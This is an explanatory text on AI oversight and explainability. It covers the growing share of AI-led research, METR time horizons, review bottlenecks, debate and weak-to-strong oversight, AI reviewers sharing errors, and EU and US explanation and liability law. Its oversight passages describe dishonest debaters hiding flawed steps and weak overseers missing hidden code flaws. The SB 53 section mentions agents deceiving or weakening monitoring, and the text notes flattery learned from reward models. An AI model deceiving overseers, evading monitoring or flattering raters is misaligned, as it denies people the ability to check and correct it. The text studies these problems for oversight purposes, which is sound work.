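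AI now does a growing share of AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The paper points out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it, and quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Researchers used to understand the training program even when they did not understand the model it produced. If they stop reading its code, they may no longer understand the program either.

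The effect on the pace of research is uncertain. METR examined it at Anthropic with unusually broad access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities have advanced at roughly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic said it did to protect information that could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment on an important part of the question because of secrecy, not the complexity of the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development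 inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help outsiders follow the pace, but they do not measure how well a company's staff understand the work.

### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, which expresses how difficult a task a model can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In one common form the curve is

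P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase per year. The longest was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a computer can check.

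A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long a model works alone. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also compares models with people who are new to a project, such as freelancers, and someone who knew the project well would often need less time.

For a supervisor, the 50% in the definition matters at least as much as the number of hours, because the model fails half the tasks of that length and someone has to find out which ones. It performs more reliably only on much shorter tasks. With β = 1, chosen here to keep the arithmetic simple, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of under 7 hours and a 99% horizon of about 16 minutes.

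Researchers disagree about how much the figures mean. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Horizons can therefore double at a steady rate even if progress isn't steady, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

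The larger dispute is about ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. METR says its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and that agents do worse on messy tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new tests for AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful.

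AI output is growing fastest where a computer can check the answer. That makes supervision easier than the time horizons alone suggest, but human checkers are already falling behind in at least one field.

### The review bottleneck

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this practice at a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

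Output per developer nearly doubled, but only after ten months. It rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. By the end, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

Reviewers could not keep up, although each handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and the additional ones were larger. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while an AI program reviewed about 84%, up from about 19%. At these rates, a team that went from 100 changes a month to 200 would go from 11 changes that no person reviewed to 64. A growing share of the human reviews were approvals without comment.

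The share of changes that developers later undid stayed the same, and so did the number of later fixes. This is evidence against the fear that quality collapses when people read less of the code. But developers undo a change only when somebody notices a problem, and a security flaw or a design that nobody understands may not cause one for years. The company was also a favorable case, since it was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on the tools. He and colleagues did not assign the tools at random, so the exact size of the tools' effect is uncertain.

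Bodkin and colleagues studied leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that output had increased while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company. Developers said that AI made their reviews faster and better, yet those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who did not. This is only an association, and the developers with the most reviews may have been the most likely to use AI.

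Researchers had long expected supervision to fail when AI produced work too advanced for experts to understand. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the amount of work may overwhelm people well before that. An expert who could understand any one of 500 changes may still not have time to read them all.

### When checking is cheaper than doing

Whether people can keep up with AI depends largely on how much work it takes to check its output. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but only a few seconds to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Computer-checked proofs are an extreme case, since checking them takes almost no human time.

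A simple model shows when it pays to delegate. Suppose a person would need T hours to do a task, an AI gets it right with probability q, and checking the result takes C hours. If the result is wrong, the person does the task after all. The expected time is

C + (1 − q) × T

Having an AI do a task, checking the result and redoing the task if the AI failed saves time on average only if C is less than qT, where C is the time the check takes, q is the chance that the AI succeeds and T is the time a person needs to do the task. For a 27-hour task that the AI completes half the time, the check must take less than 13.5 hours. If it takes 20 hours, doing the task oneself is quicker on average, even though checking takes less time than doing.

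The calculation assumes that the check is always right. A person under pressure can easily lower C by reading less, and the formula then shows a saving even though the only result may be more undetected errors. Some of the approvals without comment at the company that He and colleagues studied may be examples of this.

Letting the AI try again has limited benefit. METR examined GPT-5's performance on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes the model's time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the tasks it always failed, more attempts would only have given the supervisor more wrong answers to check.

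Some work is hard to check quickly. To show that a program has no security flaw, for example, someone must consider everything an attacker might try. A choice of research direction is even harder to check, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good. In such cases a supervisor needs nearly as much skill and time as the person or system doing the work.

### Weak supervisors and strong models

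If checking is too expensive or difficult for people, other AI systems may be able to help. Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the relevant skills.

In one proposal, called debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Proponents hope that refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, so that the judge can reach the right answer without being able to find it alone. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a long story, but the judge had to answer a question about it without reading it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate, compared with 60% without help. AI judges were right 76% of the time with a debate and 48% without help.

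These judges lacked information rather than ability. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were genuine, which gave the judges some evidence they could trust. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested debate on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was less capable. Debate usually worked better than having a single AI adviser argue for an answer that might be wrong, but on these tasks it did not consistently work better than letting the judge answer alone.

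Debate also has a theoretical problem. A dishonest debater may present an argument with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the faulty step, so the dishonest debater appears to the judge to have the better case.

A second line of research asks what happens when a strong model learns from a weak teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used a small model to label examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

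PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score when it is trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on standard language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. It recovered nearly 80% with a method that encouraged it to rely on its own confident answers. So a strong model can do better than the flawed supervision it receives, presumably because it already has the relevant knowledge and needs the labels only to identify the task. But the student usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two replies people prefer, the task closest to training a chatbot.

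Burns and colleagues acknowledge that the test differs from the real problem. The large models learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well. A future system might have to do work that no person has done well, and nobody would have the correct labels needed to measure the gap.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), studied how oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises grows. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. When the overseer was 400 points weaker, it succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate but only 10.0% when it had to detect a hidden flaw in code. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 9% of the points, so the overseers did hardly better than that with code,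 while the structure of the debate helped them a great deal.

Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI developer using these protocols in production, so companies may not be relying on them yet.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Companies already use AI to review work, and often the reviewer is the same AI that did it. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said that their organizations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

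A second reviewer is valuable mainly for catching what the first missed. Suppose an agent leaves a serious fault in 2% of its changes. A reviewer who misses 10% of these faults lets through 20 in every 10,000 changes. A reviewer that is a copy of the agent might miss 70% of them, because whatever led the agent to make the mistake also leads the copy to overlook it. It would then let through 140. A manager who only counted how many changes had been reviewed would see no difference.

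Using a different company's model helps only partly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance for a question with three wrong options. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that AI judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves.

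The objection is serious, but AI review can still be useful. Running a program is a different kind of check from reading it, and a failed test is informative whichever model wrote it. Companies can also insert known faults to measure how often an AI reviewer misses them. If the reviewer catches all of 300 independent faults, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than about 1%. This figure holds only for faults like the ones the company thought to insert.

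### Examining the people

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, a check that does not depend on a second AI. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of research or development, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. If they could not, work on it would stop until they could. Repeated failures would lead to wider restrictions, including withdrawing releases.

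Contributors would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves, and the process they followed. They would not have to explain the model's internals or the root causes of its behavior beyond what the industry as a whole understands. An audit could therefore confirm that a team knows what it built and how, without making the trained model any less opaque.

A manager who approves a change without understanding it still has some good evidence for the decision if the change has been through extensive independent testing. Bodkin and colleagues therefore go too far when they call approval without comprehension "meaningless". But the manager cannot tell what the tests left out, and a person who understands the change might be able to.

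The proposal is untested, and it would slow down any company that adopted it before its competitors did. Because the auditors would examine only a sample of projects, the limits of testing AI also apply to testing people's understanding of it. Even if the teams behind 30 randomly chosen projects all passed, there could still be up to 10% of projects that nobody at the company understood.

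## What can the law require of a system nobody can fully explain?

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. She wanted to know why. Staff who use such ratings need to know how far they can rely on them, and a court hearing a dispute about them needs evidence. Opacity affects these needs differently. A lender can often give an applicant a correct reason without understanding its own model, but a person hurt by a faulty product may have to prove what went wrong inside it.

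### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, state a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

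The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which is not binding, so lawyers disputed for years whether the right existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in the phone contract case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation, because they cannot effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it.

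Dun & Bradstreet, which had rated the customer, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her indicated very good credit, yet the refusal was based on a rating that meant she could not pay €10 a month. The explanation was easy to understand, but it apparently described a different calculation from the one that led to the refusal.

The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system does not excuse it from this duty. The Court suggested that, for a credit rating, it might be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

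The phrase "actually applied" in effect requires a faithful explanation, but the customer may be unable to tell whether she has received one. An expert in the Austrian proceedings wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give the customer the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt these disclosures as a minimum requirement.

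Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal trade secrets, and the Court rejected that blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a workable remedy for secrecy, but it helps much less if even the company doesn't understand its model, because the authority or court then receives information that nobody can interpret.

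The right is also limited because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The article still does not apply when a lender's staff actually weigh the score against other information.

### A refused loan

Suppose a lender writes to an applicant, "We would have approved your loan if your income had been 2,000 higher." This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. The lender can find one by running the model again with different inputs, without looking inside it. If there are ten inputs with 20 possible values each, trying every change to a single input takes about 200 runs. The explanation is faithful in the narrow sense that it reports an output the model itself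 produced.

The applicant earns 38,000, owes 12,000 and has been in the same job for five years. The letter gives them something to check. If the lender overlooked an annual bonus of 3,000, the correct income is 41,000 and the applicant has strong grounds to contest the refusal. If the records are right, the applicant at least knows what to aim for.

However, two very different models could lead to the same letter:

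- Lender A takes income in thousands, adds the years in the current job, subtracts half the debt in thousands, and approves anyone who scores at least 39. The applicant scores 38 + 5 − 6 = 37.
- Lender B approves anyone who earns at least 40,000 and ignores everything else.

| What the applicant does | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a raise of 2,000 in the same job | Approved (39) | Approved |
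| Pays off 4,000 of debt | Approved (39) | Refused |
| Takes a new job that pays 2,000 more | Refused (34) | Approved |

The letter is true in both cases, but an applicant who followed it by changing jobs would do worse at Lender A. A counterfactual holds everything else constant, whereas a new job resets the applicant's years in the job to zero. The applicant also can't tell from the letter that paying off debt would work at one lender but not at the other.

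It also doesn't justify the income requirement or show whether the lender treats everyone alike. If Lender B required 40,000 from women but only 36,000 from men, its letter to a woman would still be accurate. To find this out, someone would have to compare many applicants or rerun the model with the applicant's sex changed.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit, whether a person or a computer made the decision. A lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, and must either state the reasons or explain the right to obtain them. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, without leaving out a principal one.

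But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender may list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In the loan example, "income" alone could be enough, which tells the applicant less than the counterfactual does. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, though, the American duty also covers decisions by human loan officers.

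Under the interpretation, a lender may select the reasons in several ways. It may choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant has 30 points for income and 25 for payment history. If people who only just passed average 36 and 40, the larger gap is in payment history, at 15 points. If all applicants average 50 and 42, the larger gap is in income, at 20 points. A lender that gave only one reason could name either, depending on the method.

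Both methods work only if each factor has its own points. Many opaque models, like the two-unit spam filter described earlier, don't score factors separately. A lender using such a model needs another method, often a post hoc explanation.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it prevented them from giving specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions, and that not understanding their own methods was no defense. A footnote added that lenders must be able to validate a post hoc explanation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

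The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, it was one of nearly 70 guidance documents revoked that month. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency gave only general reasons, including a new policy of limiting guidance to cases where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. It also announced that it would cut back enforcement. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new CFPB circular of May 2026 with the same message, but the circular he describes resembles the withdrawn one so closely that he may have confused the two.

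The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and from Regulation B, which implements the Act, so it remained in force after the withdrawal. It also remained in force after a revision of Regulation B that took effect on July 21, 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of them to this duty.

One of those changes, the CFPB's removal of the "effects test", still matters a great deal for opaque models. Under that test, a lending practice could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended the harm. Regulators can see unequal outcomes without knowing how a model works, but evidence of intent is hard to find in its weights. Two organizations sued over the revision in October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

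States can require more. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data the AI used to refuse them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The state's rules for applying the law also cover loan servicing and debt collection, as PYMNTS reports in *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Seeing the data helps applicants whose files contain errors, but applicants whose data are correct still need to know how the model used that data.

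### Good stories and excluded models

The best argument for explanation duties is that people cannot contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The Austrian customer discovered something was wrong only because she obtained some account of her rating and could compare it with the refusal. The CFPB circular also cited court decisions on the American rule, which was meant both to discourage discrimination and to help applicants correct mistakes. A lender that must state its reasons has some incentive to avoid embarrassing ones.

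The same incentive can lead lenders to give explanations that merely sound respectable. Lender A could truthfully mention income, debt or time in the job, and might choose whichever is least likely to lead to a complaint. The danger is greater if a lender uses a language model and copies the model's explanation of its answer into the letter, because these explanations often leave out what influenced the answer. An applicant would find such a letter convincing and have no way to check it.

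Regulators can reduce this risk by preferring explanations they can test. An inspector could pick 300 letters at random and rerun the lender's model with the changes the letters describe. If the model approved the loan every time, the inspector could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that no more than about 1% of the lender's letters were false. The test would not show whether the lender had chosen the most useful thing to tell each applicant.

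Another objection is that a strict duty may exclude the more accurate system. Suppose that, among 1,000 people who would repay a loan, a readable model wrongly refuses 60 and an opaque one refuses 50. Banning the opaque model would then leave ten more people without a loan. But if the readable model's reasons let 15 of the 60 get loans by showing that their records are wrong, only 45 end up without one, five fewer than with the opaque model.

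The effect of a strict duty to explain depends on how large the accuracy gap is between readable and opaque models, and on how many mistakes people can correct. Loan applications mostly contain the kind of tabular data on which readable models perform about as well as opaque ones, so a strict duty would probably reduce accuracy little there. It would reduce accuracy far more in tasks for which no readable model performs about as well. For those tasks, it makes more sense to regulate testing and appeals than to demand an explanation that nobody can give.

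### Information for operators

A hospital or bank that buys an AI system usually knows less about it than the company that built it. The EU's 2024 AI Act addresses this for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that assess creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Developers must also provide instructions that include the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

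Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

Neither article bans black boxes or requires anyone to explain what each weight does. A developer could document an opaque tumor detector by reporting its error rate for each type of scanner and warning that nobody has tested it on children. This would help a radiologist decide when to distrust the detector, but it wouldn't explain why the detector flagged a particular spot. An override button has limited value for a supervisor who has no independent way to spot a mistake or must approve hundreds of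 decisions a day.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in credit assessment and employment, moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, is now August 2, 2028.

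Article 86 of the Act gives a right to people who are significantly harmed by a decision that an organization based on the output of certain high-risk systems. They can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right goes further than the GDPR in one respect, because it applies even when a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

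It is unclear whether people can use Article 86 today. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading the right has applied since August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. A bank could therefore argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

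### When nobody can find the defect

Kissinger asked who would be liable for the mistakes of a machine that cannot explain itself. Under the EU's product liability law of 1985, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage. If the product is an opaque system, that person might have to explain a failure that its own developer does not understand.

The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product and makes these claims easier to prove. Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a patient twice the expected dose one night, and the patient is injured. A claim could proceed as follows:

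1. The patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets, and to present it in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the pump was defective.
3. If the manufacturer does disclose it, but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient has to show only that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect. The same rule applies to the link between the defect and the injury.
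4. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the patient entered the wrong settings.

The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology and adds that claimants can show that proof would be excessively difficult without having to explain the AI system's characteristics. The pump remains opaque, but the rule shifts much of the burden of that opacity from the patient to the manufacturer, who chose the technology and is better placed to test it.

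Manufacturers keep a defense that could be important for opaque models. They are generally not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the particular company knew. Better interpretability tools could make this defense harder to use by making more faults discoverable.

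The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties also weakens claimants' position. A court must presume that a product is defective if it fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement designed to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Until the high-risk duties apply, claimants cannot establish this presumption by showing a breach of them and must rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

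The directive covers products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. Member states have until that date to write the directive into national law. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

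The new rules cover death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. They don't cover a refused loan, and the preamble excludes discrimination and purely financial loss as grounds for a claim. A separate AI liability directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### What frontier developers must disclose

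Courts usually examine a failure after it has caused harm. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is meant to give the public and the state earlier information about the most powerful models. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and imposes its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

These larger companies must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send summaries to the state of the risks from models they use internally. They may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from published documents, but must describe the kind of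 information they removed and why.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring counts as an incident only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that weakens monitoring because it misunderstands an instruction, as OpenAI thought its own agents might have done, would probably not meet this definition.

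SB 53 produces evidence about tests and precautions, but it does not require anyone to explain how a model reaches its outputs. The evidence is only as reliable as the tests. Outsiders can still hold a company to account, because the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already be out of date. According to Kaplan, most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it, including some of the most advanced. If Kaplan counts operations the way the statute does, Anthropic could release one of those models without the report SB 53 requires for a frontier model. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether lawmakers should update the definitions.

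## What does it mean to turn human activity into data?

Kissinger feared that AI might diminish human competence "and the human condition itself as it turns it into data." The last "it" could refer to the human condition, in which case people become records that a machine sorts and predicts. It could also refer to competence, in which case a skill becomes a dataset from which a machine can reproduce it without the skilled person. Both are datafication, the recording of human activity in a form that machines can analyze or learn from, but they threaten different things. A shop can predict what a customer will buy without taking over any of the customer's skills, and a company can train a model on a translator's work without being interested in the translator as a person.

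### People as records

In his essay for The Atlantic, Kissinger wrote that on the internet "individuals turn into data, and data become regnant". He had search engines in mind, which learn to predict each user's preferences and let other parties use the results for political or commercial purposes.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier popularized the word datafication in their 2013 book *Big Data*. Open Education Alberta's textbook chapter *Datafication, Dataism, and Dataveillance* defines it as turning human experiences that nobody had quantified before into data. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier distinguished this from digitization. Scanning a page digitizes it, but datafying it also requires software that turns the scanned picture into words a computer can search. They were mostly hopeful about what such data could reveal, but they warned against punishing people for things they were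 merely likely to do.

The media scholar José van Dijck, in *Datafication, dataism and dataveillance* (2014), questioned the widespread belief that online platforms can measure human behavior objectively, which she called "dataism". For example, a platform's count of a person's "friends" is a count of clicks on a button that the platform designed. Shoshana Zuboff, in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), focused more on who profits, arguing that companies treat human experience as free raw material, turn it into behavioral data and sell predictions based on it.

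Employers also use such records to judge their staff and predict what they will do. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) quotes Wilneida Negrón of the labor nonprofit Coworker, who says employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behavior.

Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are about to quit. A model correctly flags 40 of them but also flags 95 (10%) of the other 950. About 70% of the 135 people flagged have no plans to leave. Their manager might stop promoting them because of a prediction they have probably never heard of.

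### Skill as a dataset

Tacit knowledge is skill that a person can exercise but cannot fully put into words. Most people can recognize a friend's face in a crowd but could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge*).

For a long time this protected many skills from automation, because a programmer cannot write down a rule that nobody can state. A column in *Communications of the ACM* notes that people often use Polanyi's line to sum up the main obstacle to early AI, especially in perception. Machine learning gets around this obstacle by using examples instead of rules. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) gives the example of an email refusing an employee a raise. A language model will probably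 write it in a professional and conciliatory tone, although no programmer defined either word.

This does not make the skill less opaque, because the expert could not state the rule and nobody can read it from the weights after training. Another question in the column is whether AI has to learn from data what people already know explicitly. If a shop gives refunds within 30 days, a programmer can write that rule in one line that anyone can check. A model trained on past refunds might learn roughly the same rule along with the mistakes staff made in applying it, and it would be hard to tell whether it had.

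A model can learn only from what the recording contains. Customer-support chats are a favorable case, because both sides type everything they want the other to know. A nurse's notes would leave out what the nurse felt when pressing on a patient's abdomen.

### How a model learns from demonstrations

Training a model to copy experts takes four steps:

1. A company records many situations, such as customers' messages, together with what an expert did in each.
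2. The model takes in a situation and gives each possible action a probability.
3. The training algorithm measures how improbable the model considered the experts' actual choices.
4. It adjusts the weights to make those choices more probable, and repeats the process.

The quantity that the algorithm reduces is

L = −Σ log p(action | situation)

The sum covers every recorded example. It is the same measure as the pretraining loss described earlier, with the expert's action in place of the next token.

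Suppose a customer writes, "I can't log in." In ten recorded chats that began this way, experts asked a question first in eight and sent a password-reset link in two. If p is the probability the model gives to asking a question, then L = −8 ln p − 2 ln(1 − p).

| Probability of asking a question | L |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 6.93 |
| 0.70 | 5.26 |
| 0.80 | 5.00 |
| 0.90 | 5.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.29 |

For an untrained model that considers both actions equally likely, L is 6.93. Training moves the model's probability of asking a question toward 0.8, where L is lowest, so it ends up asking as often as the experts did, but it doesn't learn why they asked. If both reset links were mistakes, the model learns to make the same mistake a fifth of the time. Developers can reduce this problem by labeling each chat with its result or by relying more on the best workers.

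Copying becomes harder when a task has many steps. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of steps has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without one (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After a mistake, the model may face a situation that the recordings don't cover, because the experts never got into it. In 2011 Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed letting the model act, asking experts what they would have done in the situations it reached, and adding their answers to the data.

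People's judgments can also serve as training data. A rater sees two replies, A and B, and chooses the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score r such that

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters choose A three times out of four, training pushes its score about 1.1 above B's. The developer then adjusts the main model to write replies that score highly. The ratings capture a different part of tacit knowledge, because people can often recognize a tactful reply that they could not have written. The model also learns what raters like, which may include flattery.

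### Recording people at work

Some companies pay experts for demonstrations. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at $150 an hour, to help train its AI to build financial models. AI companies also want to buy existing records of work, according to *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*, a WIRED article listed by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group.

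Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a tool that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was installing on its US employees' computers in April. The tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and took occasional screenshots. Meta wanted its models to get better at simple tasks such as choosing from dropdown menus. Andy Stone, a company spokesperson, said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess employees' performance, and had safeguards for sensitive content.

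Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company was working toward a future in which "our agents primarily do the work" and people direct, review and help improve them. The agents would automatically detect where people had felt the need to intervene. Such corrections are valuable because they show what an expert does after the model has gone wrong, which is the reason Ross and colleagues identified.

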